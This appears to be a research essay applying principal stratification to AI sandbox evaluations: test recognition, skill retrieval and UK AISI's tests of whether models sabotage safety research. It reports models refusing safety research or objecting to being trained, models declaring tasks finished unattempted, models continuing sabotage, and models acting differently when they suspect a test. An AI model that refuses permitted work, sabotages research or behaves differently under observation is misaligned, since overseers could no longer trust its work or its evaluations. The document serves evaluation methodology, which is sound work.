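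The objection about decisions is weaker for sandbox evaluations than in the clinic. An evaluator deciding whether to repair the tools or make the tasks more realistic is changing the whole test, so does not need to know the stratum of any particular task. An estimate that most of the gap comes from sandbox-only units would be useful even if nobody could identify one of them. The objection about evidence still applies in full. In the invented example, the sandbox appears to suppress misbehaviour in never-recognising units, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on which assumption is chosen.

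### The method in drug regulation

Regulators' official guidance on clinical trials includes principal stratification. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for drug regulators and companies, adopted E9(R1), its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, on 20 November 2019. The FDA published it as guidance for industry in May 2021 under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*.

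An estimand is a precise description of the effect that a trial sets out to estimate. The addendum deals with intercurrent events, which happen after randomisation and affect the meaning or existence of the outcome, such as stopping a drug early. It lists five strategies for them. Recognition would count as an intercurrent event in a sandbox evaluation, and each strategy has a counterpart there:

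| ICH strategy | How it treats the event | Counterpart for recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whether or not the event occurs | Compare all runs in both arms |
| Composite | Makes the event part of the outcome | Count a recognised run as a failed test |
| While on treatment | Uses the response before the event | Score behaviour only up to the point of recognition |
| Hypothetical | Considers what would happen without the event | Estimate behaviour if the model had no suspicion |
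| Principal stratum | Restricts the population by potential events | Compare the arms within, for example, never-recognising units |

The strategies define different effects, so an evaluator has to choose a strategy before choosing a statistical technique. In the example, the treatment policy comparison gives −9 points, while the principal stratum strategy gives −18 or 0 depending on the stratum.

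*The estimands framework*, a primer in the medical journal BMJ, illustrates that last choice with an asthma trial of the drug dupilumab. Researchers could study patients who would not stop treatment early on either dupilumab or placebo, or patients who would not stop early on dupilumab, whatever they would do on placebo. The effect may differ between these two populations. Similarly, an evaluator who wants the effect "when the model does not recognise the test" could mean units that go unrecognised in both arms, or every unit that goes unrecognised in the sandbox. Under monotonicity the two groups are the same, but without it the second also includes deployment-only units.

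Principal stratification is still disputed, even though the guideline includes it. Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics in Medicine*, welcome the discussion that the addendum started but regret that it has led investigators to propose principal stratum, hypothetical or while-on-treatment strategies for the main outcomes of many trials.

The two sides met at a panel on estimands, published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows which people would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, in the trial or in the next population, and that behaviour often changes once a trial's results come out. He was less troubled by effects on compliers, which a blinded trial can identify under reasonable assumptions if the control group has no access to the treatment. Devan Mehrotra answered that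 his team had made a principal-stratum effect the main target of an HIV vaccine trial and had prespecified the analysis. Their vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so they needed to know how it affected the amount of virus in people who became infected anyway.

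## An agent that decides when to use a skill: strata for random runs

Dawid and Didelez doubt that a patient whose reactions are partly random belongs to any stratum. This is a practical problem with language models, because a model may recognise a test in one run of a task and miss it in the next. The closest published work, Zhang's *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), deals with a different post-treatment variable. It reviews evaluations of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents can look up a skill, a written procedure for some kind of task. Each agent decides whether to look one up, so retrieval happens after the evaluator has set the arm and may depend on how the run is going. Zhang names principal stratification as the way to define one of the effects these evaluations seek to measure, and shows why random runs make that effect hard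 to pin down.

### Selection within a task

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) ran 17 models on programming and mathematics tasks. Each model attempted each task twice, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. A simple evaluation would use only the runs with the tool and compare tasks where the model retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't. By that comparison, on one sample of 80 programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 did 31.6 points better on the tasks where it retrieved a skill. But when Cho and Park compared its runs on those same tasks with and without the tool, it did 9.1 points worse with the tool.

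The two results differ because models retrieve more on some kinds of task than on others. Cho and Park confirmed this with the runs without a tool, in which the two sets of tasks already had different success rates. Comparing each task with itself removes that difference but leaves the differences between runs of the same task. Zhang's main contribution is to separate these out.

Every task has an expected success rate with the tool and another without it, averaged over all the runs that the model might produce. Zhang splits the paired difference, measured on pairs in which the model retrieved, into three terms:

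paired difference = average effect on the tasks + luck of the retrieving runs − luck of their partner runs

Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two runs, m₁ and m₀ are the task's expected success rates in the two arms, and E is an average over the pairs in which the model retrieved. The three terms are E(m₁ − m₀), E(Y₁ − m₁) and E(Y₀ − m₀). "Luck" means how much better a set of runs did than the same tasks usually do in that arm. Retrieving runs have bad luck if an agent searches more often after an early mistake, as in Zhang's example. The partner runs' luck depends on the coupling. It is zero on average if the two runs are independent, but can take other values if they share a source of randomness.

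Zhang illustrates this with a coin. Suppose all tasks are identical, a run succeeds when a fair coin lands heads, and the skill module has no effect. The agent retrieves exactly when the coin for its run lands heads, so every retrieving run succeeds. If the partner runs flip their own coins, half of them succeed, and the module appears to produce a gain of 0.5. If both runs in a pair use the same coin, all the partner runs succeed too, and the gain is 0. In a third case, which Zhang does not include, the runs share a coin but the partner run succeeds on tails. No partner run then succeeds, and the apparent gain is 1. Each arm succeeds half the time in all three cases, so the arms' success rates can't be used to determine which gain is correct.

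In this example, the exclusion restriction also holds only with the shared coin. Under the restriction, an agent that never retrieves has the same outcome in both arms, as one would expect, since it gets nothing from the module. With separate coins, the runs without retrieval always fail while the runs paired with them in the other arm succeed half the time, an apparent loss of 0.5. For single runs, the exclusion restriction is therefore partly an assumption about the coupling, even when the arm has no effect.

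Cho and Park gave both runs of a task the same seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. This links the runs, but Zhang points out that nobody knows how. The prompt is different without the tool, so the same random numbers may determine quite different things in the two runs. Cho and Park themselves call their measure a "protocol-conditional paired outcome signal" and say that it is not an unbiased causal effect.

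The uncertainty affects how to interpret one of their more striking results. When they replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, DeepSeek-V3.2 still did 10.2 points worse on the tasks where it retrieved. The filler may have distracted the model, but if the model searches mainly when a run is already going badly, some of the loss would appear whatever text it retrieved.

Recognition raises the same problem. Suppose an evaluator runs each task once in each arm and keeps the tasks where the model recognised the test in the sandbox run. The tasks match, but a model that explores thoroughly in a given run may be more likely to find both a fake file and an opportunity to cheat. The evaluator would then be comparing unusual sandbox runs with deployment runs that may be ordinary.

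### Two effects that people confuse

Zhang distinguishes two questions that results of this kind tend to raise. The first is how having the module changes the outcome among runs or tasks in which the agent would retrieve if it could, which is the effect principal stratification defines. The second is what loading the skill at a particular moment does, compared with not loading it, when the run is identical up to that moment. To answer the second question, an evaluator has to intervene on the loading itself.

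The module can have a positive effect among runs that retrieve even if retrieving achieves nothing. This happens when short descriptions of the skills in the prompt help on every task but the full texts are useless. Likewise, the effect of the sandbox in sandbox-only units can include the effect of blocking as well as that of recognition.

Skill retrieval is simpler than recognition in one respect. An agent without a skill library cannot retrieve from it, so no run retrieves only when the library is absent, and monotonicity holds by design. Whether the agent retrieves in the run with the library therefore determines the stratum, and only the effect within the stratum depends on the coupling. Recognition can happen in either arm, so the sizes of its strata also depend on the coupling.

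Zhang found no potential-outcome model in the review's sample of both how retrieval varies across runs of one task and how the arms are coupled. The sample is about a hundred papers that Zhang chose for relevance, so such a model may exist elsewhere.

### Models, tasks and runs as units

A principal stratum needs units that have a definite yes or no in each arm. In a sandbox evaluation, the unit could be the model, the task or the run.

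A whole model is a poor unit of analysis because it recognises the sandbox in some tests and not in others. Someone could sort many models by their recognition rates, but a developer deciding whether to release one model wants to know about that model, and a single unit provides no group to average over.

Tasks are better units, and the invented example of 1,000 units works if each unit is a task on which the model always behaves the same way, but real models rarely do. Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Runs still aren't repeatable in practice, because the servers that run the model introduce small differences. Zhang cites a study in which, under one configuration, more than 90% of repeated continuations diverged at temperature zero although the model hadn't changed.

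In a single run, the agent either uses the skill or doesn't, but the run happens only once, in one arm. The obvious match is a run of the same task in the other arm, but there are countless possible runs to choose from. The same problem arises in principle with patients. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that statisticians usually assume a person's two potential outcomes exist together and have a joint probability distribution, though nobody can ever sample from it.

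An evaluator can draw such a sample from a model by treating each task and seed together as one unit. If the evaluator controls the software, the seed and the environment, each unit has a definite result in each arm, and the evaluator can compute both. This seems to reveal each unit's hidden stratum, but that stratum now depends partly on how the software turns the seed into text.

### Three couplings with the same recognition rates

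Suppose the model recognises a certain task as a test with probability 0.6 in the sandbox and 0.1 in deployment. Imagine that each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model recognises the task as a test if the number is below 0.6 in the sandbox or below 0.1 in deployment.

Under a monotone coupling, a run keeps the same number in both arms, so every run that triggers recognition in deployment also does so in the sandbox. Under an independent coupling, the run draws a new number in the other arm. Under an opposed coupling, a run with the number u in the sandbox gets 1 − u in deployment, so the runs most prone to recognition in one arm are the least prone in the other.

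| Coupling | Sandbox-only | Always-recognising | Deployment-only | Never-recognising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Opposed | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The sandbox-only share is 0.6 − 0.1 in the top row, 0.6 × 0.9 in the middle row, and the full 0.6 in the bottom row. Every row gives the same behaviour in each arm, so no number of runs can show which is right. The monotone and opposed rows are the same two divisions that fitted the totals in the invented example. One division was true in that example, even if nobody could see it, because each unit had a fixed pair of responses. When runs are random, there is no single division to find, even though the evaluator knows everything about the model's behaviour on the task in each arm.

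For patients, monotonicity is an empirical claim that may be false, but for runs of a task with these probabilities, an analyst can make it true by choosing the monotone coupling. The ratio of deployment-only to sandbox-only units ranges from zero in the top row to one sixth in the bottom row, the same range that left the effect on sandbox-only units uncertain in the earlier example. If the units are runs, part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of definition, and more data would not reduce that part.

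An evaluator who runs each task once in each arm, with fresh randomness, will see the middle row. In about 4% of pairs, the model will recognise a test in deployment but not in the sandbox. Independent runs produce such pairs even if the sandbox makes recognition more likely on every task, so they need not be units on which the sandbox prevents recognition.

Zhang makes a similar point about harm. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time both with and without a module, the chance that it succeeds without the module and fails with it in a pair of runs is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how the two runs are coupled. With independent runs, a quarter of the pairs seem to show harm from a module that does nothing.

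### Replaying a run's random choices

Researchers have a method for saying what a particular run would have been under another prompt. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced it to ask whether a patient who died under one treatment policy would have lived under another. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applied it to text.

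At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampler, the part of the software that picks one, takes the logarithm of each probability and adds a random number drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The added numbers are the only source of randomness in the run, so an analyst can save them, change the prompt, and rerun the model with the same numbers.

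Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story about a Captain Lyra, changing her name to Maeve at the start. The new story diverged from the original after a few words with fresh random numbers, and after a couple of sentences with the saved ones. In the version with saved numbers, the captain found her lost love, while the original had ended in regret. They also tested two small models on 2,000 questions, and text generated with the saved numbers stayed closer to the original than text generated with fresh ones.

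To apply the method to a sandbox, an evaluator would take a run in which the model recognised the test, replace the sandbox prompt with the deployment prompt, and replay the saved numbers. The result would determine the run's stratum. No published evaluation appears to have done this.

The assignment would depend on the sampler. Oberst and Sontag show why with four possible results, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. A simple sampler lays the results end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number falls. If it picked the second result under the original action, the same random number gives the third result under the new action when the results lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but the fourth when they lie in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Both samplers produce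 every result with the right frequency under both actions, so nobody could determine from data which one was used.

The Gumbel method rules out some odd answers of this kind because it has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Roughly, the replay switches from the original result to another only if the change has made the other result relatively more likely. They prove that this implies monotonicity when there are only two possible results. So if a single draw between "test" and "not a test" determined recognition, the method would give a sandbox-only share of 0.50.

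But in a real run, recognition emerges over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Once the replayed text departs from the original, the saved numbers apply to different sentences, and stability for each token does not guarantee monotonicity for the run. The share could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60. Chatzi and colleagues add that the stability guarantee can fail even for single tokens when the sampler considers only the most probable ones, as is common.

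Researchers who use the method acknowledge that it is a choice. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write that data cannot in general identify counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has a precedent in psychologists' models of human choice.

Even if the coupling is taken from a deployed model's actual sampler, the resulting strata tell us little about what the model is disposed to do, because they depend on how the sampler is implemented. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in the widely used PyTorch library works in the Gumbel way. An engineer could replace it with one that gives every text the same probability as before. Runs would then move between strata, although users would notice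 nothing and the model would be no more or less dangerous.

Tokens may not be the right level for a replay. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent chooses option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In another scene, option 2 means facing a lion. A token-level replay makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, and so turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. The paper's method instead carries over the meaning of the choice, here caution. It also leaves the overall probabilities in each scene unchanged, so it is another legitimate coupling and can give a different answer about the same run.

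Shared random numbers are still useful for estimating averages. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same questions and found that sharing the numbers gave the same average differences with up to 75% fewer samples. Fewer samples are needed because the difference between two results varies less when they tend to rise and fall together. A comparison of one model in two environments might benefit less, because the prompts differ. But the average effect of the sandbox doesn't depend on the coupling, so an evaluator can try sharing the numbers without biasing the estimate.

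### Sorting tasks by their probabilities

An evaluator can get round the coupling by running the same model on the same task a hundred times in each arm. For each task, the evaluator estimates the probability that the model recognises the sandbox as a test and the probability that it mistakes deployment for one. This pair of probabilities defines the task's stratum, so there is no need to ask which stratum each run is in.

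In statistics, *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) traces the idea of potential outcomes as probabilities to work by Sander Greenland in 1987. In *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic*, Small, Tan and colleagues (2014) applied it to studies where the four compliance groups make little sense. They looked at premature babies in Pennsylvania and used the mother's distance from a specialist hospital as the encouragement to give birth there. Whether a given mother would have gone to the specialist hospital if she had lived nearer depends on the bus routes at the new address and the traffic that day, so she has a probability of going from each distance rather than a fixed type.

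An example with invented numbers shows what the pair offers. It has the same totals as the earlier one:

| Tasks | Recognition in sandbox | Recognition in deployment | Misbehaviour in sandbox | Misbehaviour in deployment | Effect of sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 200 | 60% | 10% | 7% | 12% | −5 points |
| 500 | 90% | 10% | 4% | 20% | −16 points |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 5.2% | 14.2% | −9.0 points |

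Each effect in the table is the difference between the arms for a known list of tasks. It requires neither the exclusion restriction nor principal ignorability, and it doesn't depend on the coupling. The evaluator can also read the tasks in the bottom group to look for what reveals the sandbox. They can check monotonicity instead of assuming it, by seeing whether the sandbox lowers the probability of recognition on any task.

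This partly answers Dawid and Didelez's objection, because a task's pair of probabilities is a real, measurable feature of the task and the model together. But the pair does not determine the outcome of any particular run, as they would require for strata of runs.

Medical statisticians find strata of this kind harder to work with. Zorzetto, Canale and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Principal Stratification with Continuous Post-Treatment Variables*, explain that a continuous variable produces infinitely many strata, and that the usual cut-offs between high and low are often arbitrary. They define strata by whether the treatment is expected to raise a unit's value, lower it or leave it unchanged, which is close to sorting tasks by the difference between their two probabilities.

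But each of their units appears in only one arm, so a model has to fill in the other value. *Principal stratification with continuous treatments and continuous post-treatment variables* (Antonelli, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that principal ignorability alone is not enough in such cases. The analyst must also make a restrictive assumption about how the potential values are related, or use a parametric model instead. *Semiparametric Localized Principal Stratification Analysis with Continuous Strata* (2024) links the two values with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. This is the same coupling problem, but between a patient's two values instead of between runs. With repeated runs in both arms, an evaluator can estimate both probabilities for each task and see how they are related across tasks.

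### From the effect of the sandbox to the effect of recognition

The table gives effects of the sandbox. Attributing them to recognition still requires the exclusion restriction, which says that the arm affects misbehaviour only through recognition. If that holds, the effect of recognition is the sandbox's effect divided by the change in the probability of recognition, which is −5 ÷ 0.5 = −10 points for the middle group and −16 ÷ 0.8 = −20 points for the bottom one.

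Applied to all the tasks together, the complier formula again gives −9 ÷ 0.5 = −18 points. Small and colleagues show that when compliance is a matter of probability, this number is a weighted average of the effects in the different groups. Each group's weight is its size multiplied by how much the encouragement changes its probability of using the skill. In the example, the 300 tasks in the top group have no weight, the middle group has a weight of 200 × 0.5 = 100, and the bottom group has a weight of 500 × 0.8 = 400, so the weighted average of −10 and −20 is −18.

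The interpretation needs what Small and colleagues call stochastic monotonicity, which here means that the sandbox does not lower the probability of recognition in any group. Any group where it does gets a negative weight, and the result is no longer an average. Small and colleagues define the groups finely enough to capture every shared cause of the treatment and the outcome. For runs, this would include anything that varies within a task and affects both recognition and misbehaviour, such as how thoroughly the model happens to explore. Checking the condition task by task is therefore informative but not conclusive.

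The top group has the same recognition probability in both arms, so a large effect there would point to something other than a change in how often the model recognises a test, most obviously blocking. An effect of zero is weaker evidence. The sandbox may block nothing, or it may block some misbehaviour while also shifting recognition from runs in which the model would have misbehaved to runs in which it wouldn't, so that the two changes cancel. This shift is possible because equal probabilities don't guarantee that the model recognises the test in the same kinds of run.

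Sorting tasks into groups also doesn't make it safe to compare recognised with unrecognised runs within a group. Zhang's luck terms arise within a single task, so they would remain even if every task in the group had the same pair of probabilities.

### How many runs, and of what

The probabilities are estimates, and they are poor when there are few runs. If the true probability of recognition is 10%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points after 20 runs and 3 after 100. In Zhang's example, a module has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time on every task. With three runs per arm, the agent will do worse with the module on about 34% of tasks by chance. Adding tasks would make that figure more stable but would not bring it closer to the true value of zero.

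Zhang suggests either reporting which tasks the evaluator can confidently call affected and which are only possibly affected, or fitting a model of how effects vary across tasks and stating its assumptions. An evaluator who sorts tasks by recognition should also measure misbehaviour in separate runs from those used for sorting. Otherwise a few unusual runs may put a task in the high-recognition group, and the same runs will then distort its misbehaviour rate.

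The runs must also be comparable with one another. If the agent remembers earlier attempts, or if those attempts have altered the environment, a hundred runs are not repeats of the same task. The estimates apply only to the version of the model tested, since retraining may change both probabilities.

The hardest requirement to meet is repeated runs in deployment, because a real user makes a particular request once, in the middle of particular work. Copying the request and rerunning it creates another artificial environment, in which the model may notice that the files are stale or that nobody replies. The sandbox probability is therefore much easier to estimate than the deployment probability. An evaluator who can't repeat real requests could instead group similar ones and estimate a single probability for each group. The evaluator would then have to assume that the requests in a group resemble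 each other in whatever matters for recognition and misbehaviour, an assumption that repeated runs had made unnecessary.

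## UK AISI's research-sabotage tests: refusals and discarded conversations

Refusal is easier to observe than recognition because it is usually explicit in the model's output. But a model cannot sabotage a task it never starts, so a refused run has no sabotage outcome to compare between the arms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, report no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but two frequently refused to do the research.

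### A simulated AI laboratory

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.5 Preview), and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, on tasks meant to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. An assistant whose goals conflicted with a task's aim could deliberately do the task badly, for example by writing poor training data.

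AISI built its simulated laboratory on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. A second model, called the auditor, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls. Without a fixed setup, the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so AISI gave it a set list of tools and a detailed system prompt that imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

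Each scenario combines four factors:

| Factor | What varies |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Safety-relevant, such as reducing a model's self-preservation, or general, such as improving its mathematics |
| Research activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors |
| Replacement threat | The research changes the assistant's own model, or a different one |
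| Autonomy | The assistant works alone, or with a simulated user |

A language model graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share of them. AISI staff read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm. In most of these, the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a second-best choice. Reading flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues say the grader was hard to tune without any confirmed examples of sabotage.

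In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This shows that a simulated setting need not suppress all misbehaviour, but it is weak evidence about the sabotage result because it concerns a different behaviour in a later model.

Another model searched the transcripts for statements that the situation might be a test. Opus 4.5 Preview made such statements in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These counts include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning. Anthropic writes in the system card for the finished Opus 4.5 that mentions of testing rose during the rest of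 training to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

### Refusal as the counterpart of death

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused safety-relevant research much more often than general research. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the research threatened to replace the assistant. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. In other cases they objected to helping train themselves, or to making broad changes without human approval.

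The sabotage outcome of a refused task is undefined, like the lung scores of patients who died in the ALS trial. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes this from censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody records it. The sandbox's effect on sabotage is therefore defined only for units where the model would engage with the task in both arms.

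As an invented example, suppose a model engages with 60% of 1,000 tasks in the sandbox and 90% in deployment. Of the tasks it engages with, it sabotages 2% in the sandbox and 3% in deployment. The first rate is based on 600 tasks and the second on 900, and the extra 300 may be quite different from the rest. The gap between the rates suggests that the sandbox suppresses sabotage slightly, but it may partly reflect this difference in tasks.

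Monotonicity means here that the sandbox never leads the model to take on a task that it would refuse in deployment. If it holds, all 600 tasks that the model engages with in the sandbox are always-engaging, and the strata are as follows:

| Stratum | Units | Sabotage in the sandbox | Sabotage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-engaging | 600 | 2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Engaging only in deployment | 300 | undefined | 0% to 9% |
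| Never-engaging | 100 | undefined | undefined |

There are 27 cases of sabotage in deployment (3% of 900). If all of them are among the always-engaging tasks, the rate there is 27/600, or 4.5%, and if none are, the rate is zero. By the same reasoning as in the trial with quality-of-life scores, the effect of the sandbox on always-engaging tasks lies between −2.5 and +2 percentage points. The sandbox may suppress sabotage, increase it or do neither, and collecting more runs of the same kind would not show which.

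An evaluator could avoid the undefined outcomes by counting every refusal as no sabotage. The rates would then be 1.2% of all tasks in the sandbox and 2.7% in deployment. These figures are useful for estimating how much sabotage will occur, since a model does no hidden damage to work it openly declines. They don't show whether the model behaves differently once it has started a task, because the 1.5-point difference combines the effect of the extra refusals with any change in behaviour.

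AISI found no sabotage, so suppose instead that the 600 engaged runs in the sandbox contained none. The true rate could still be 0.5%, since that rate would produce no cases in 600 independent runs about one time in twenty. The refusals leave much more doubt than chance does. Even if the exclusion restriction holds, so that the always-engaging tasks would be free of sabotage in deployment too, the runs give no evidence about the 300 tasks that the model would take on only in deployment.

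Those tasks may well be the more dangerous ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made Petri's tests more realistic by having the auditor revise each message using criticism from a copy of the model under test. In the ordinary tests, the auditor often announced the harm and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic versions, the auditor placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it, even after noticing the problem in its reasoning. Its refusals in the ordinary tests had concealed this behaviour. However, the revised conversations also followed their original instructions less closely, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

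### A case where the strata are visible

A study of a different behaviour shows how misleading it can be to compare only completed answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested several versions of one model on questions about social groups that the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer. The correct response is "unknown", and a model that answers anyway may pick the person who fits a stereotype. Safety training made the model abstain much more often, and the share of all questions with a stereotyped answer fell from 17.2% to 6.7%. But among the questions the model answered, the stereotyped share rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, which could be misread as evidence that the training made the model more prejudiced.

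Han explains that the training affects which questions the model answers, so comparing shares among the answered questions conditions on a post-treatment variable. The training turned 827 stereotyped answers into abstentions and only 11 abstentions into stereotyped answers.

Both versions received the same questions at temperature zero, and Han's counts show which questions each version answered. Han does not calculate a principal effect, but the counts make it possible. Excluding unreadable responses, there were 564 questions that both versions answered. On these, the stereotyped share was 93.4% before the safety training and 92.9% after it, a decrease of half a point rather than the apparent increase of almost 7 points.

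The counts also show whether monotonicity holds, which here means that the training never leads the model to answer a question on which it would otherwise abstain. There are 11 exceptions, compared with 995 questions that went from answered to abstained. Using only the totals for each version and assuming monotonicity would give bounds of about −7 to +32 points. Han's data give a single number because both versions received the same questions. Getting a single number for sabotage scenarios would require running the same tasks in deployment.

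### Whether a sandbox only adds refusals

If monotonicity fails in the sabotage example, as few as 500 tasks may be always-engaging, because engagement rates of 60% and 90% must overlap on at least half the tasks. The bounds then widen to −5.4 and +2.4 points. The evidence for monotonicity is mixed.

In its favour, suspicion of a test often goes with refusal. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they elicited the most talk of testing. The model refused in 34.7% of the runs where it didn't mention a test. It refused in 42.6% of those where it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and in 79.8% of those where it wrote that the user might be testing its safety.

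Part of this pattern arises because some requests prompt both suspicion and refusal. When every request is given equal weight, the first and last figures are closer together, at 38.8% and 73.6%. Experiments on whether mentioning a test changes a model's behaviour have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one in which such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more, and another in which they had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models.

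The difference between the two kinds of suspicion also suggests how monotonicity could fail. A real request might look to the model like a safety test, while the sandbox version, with its tidy files and clear instructions, looks like a capability test. If the pattern in Qwen3-32B is causal, the model would then be more likely to refuse the real request than the sandbox one.

In AISI's tests, a change to the sandbox affected two models in opposite ways. AISI removed the instructions that told the auditor to look for misalignment from some of the general research scenarios. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5 Preview. This isn't a direct test of monotonicity, because both versions were sandboxes, but an evaluator can't assume that a gentler or more natural test always reduces refusals.

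In medical statistics, Yang and Ding (2018) also call monotonicity "often doubtful" in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*. They narrow the bounds using detailed information on how long patients survived before and after the outcome was measured.

Autonomous scenarios provide something comparable. An assistant working alone had a tool for reporting that it had finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often called it without attempting the task. When a model stopped working without calling the tool, the auditor sent automatic reminders. Both models sometimes took on the task after two or three reminders, so the engagement rate depends on how many the auditor sends. A task that a model takes on after two reminders may be more like an always-engaging task than one it still refuses after five is.

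Refusals are much rarer in newer models. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of 297 scenarios in which Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused and none of the models sabotaged research unprompted. If a model engages with nearly every task in the sandbox, then nearly every task it would take on in deployment is always-engaging, whether or not monotonicity holds. The finding of no unprompted sabotage then applies to almost all the relevant tasks, though the models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to.

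In the same round, AISI also had another model start a sabotage attempt and then gave the unfinished work to the model being tested, so the test did not depend on that model's willingness to begin sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. These rates measure what a model does from a starting point it might never reach by itself.

### Rolling back a conversation

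In Petri, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Souly and colleagues say this often happens after the model under test refuses or shows signs of recognising the test. One scenario can therefore produce several versions of the same conversation, called branches.

According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the model under test keeps no record of a discarded branch, but the auditor does and can adjust its approach. In the example there, a user who has not slept for two days wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. If the model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The later branch then differs from the earlier one by more than chance, because the auditor has changed the request in response to what the model did.

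Discarding a branch may also censor an outcome. If the auditor rolls back because the model mentioned a test, the model might otherwise have carried on and either done the work honestly or sabotaged it. A refusal that the model would have maintained, by contrast, leaves no outcome to observe. A reader of the final transcript would need to know why each branch ended to tell these cases apart.

Souly and colleagues count events in three ways, and the choice matters because the auditor decides when to stop. The "last branch" score uses only the final version of each conversation. The "any branch" score counts an event if it happens in at least one branch. The third score is the proportion of each conversation's branches that contain the event, averaged over conversations.

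Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions a test in 30% of branches, independently each time. The auditor rolls back after each mention, up to a limit of three branches.

| Score | Share of conversations with a mention |
|---|---|
| Last branch | 2.7% |
| Average over branches | 17.4% |
| Any branch | 30% |

The model behaves the same way in every row. The last branch contains a mention only if all three do, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The any-branch score is 30% because a conversation without a mention in its first branch stops there. The average is 17.4% because 21% of conversations have a mention in one of two branches, 6.3% in two of three and 2.7% in all three, which contribute 10.5, 4.2 and 2.7 percentage points.

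A last-branch score selects on a post-treatment variable because a branch becomes the last one partly by containing no refusal and no visible mention of a test. This resembles discarding recognised runs, except that rolling back keeps the tasks that discarding would remove and replaces their suspicious conversations with ones in which the auditor has found a better approach. The sandbox arm then has more than one version, since some tasks get the first wording and others the third.

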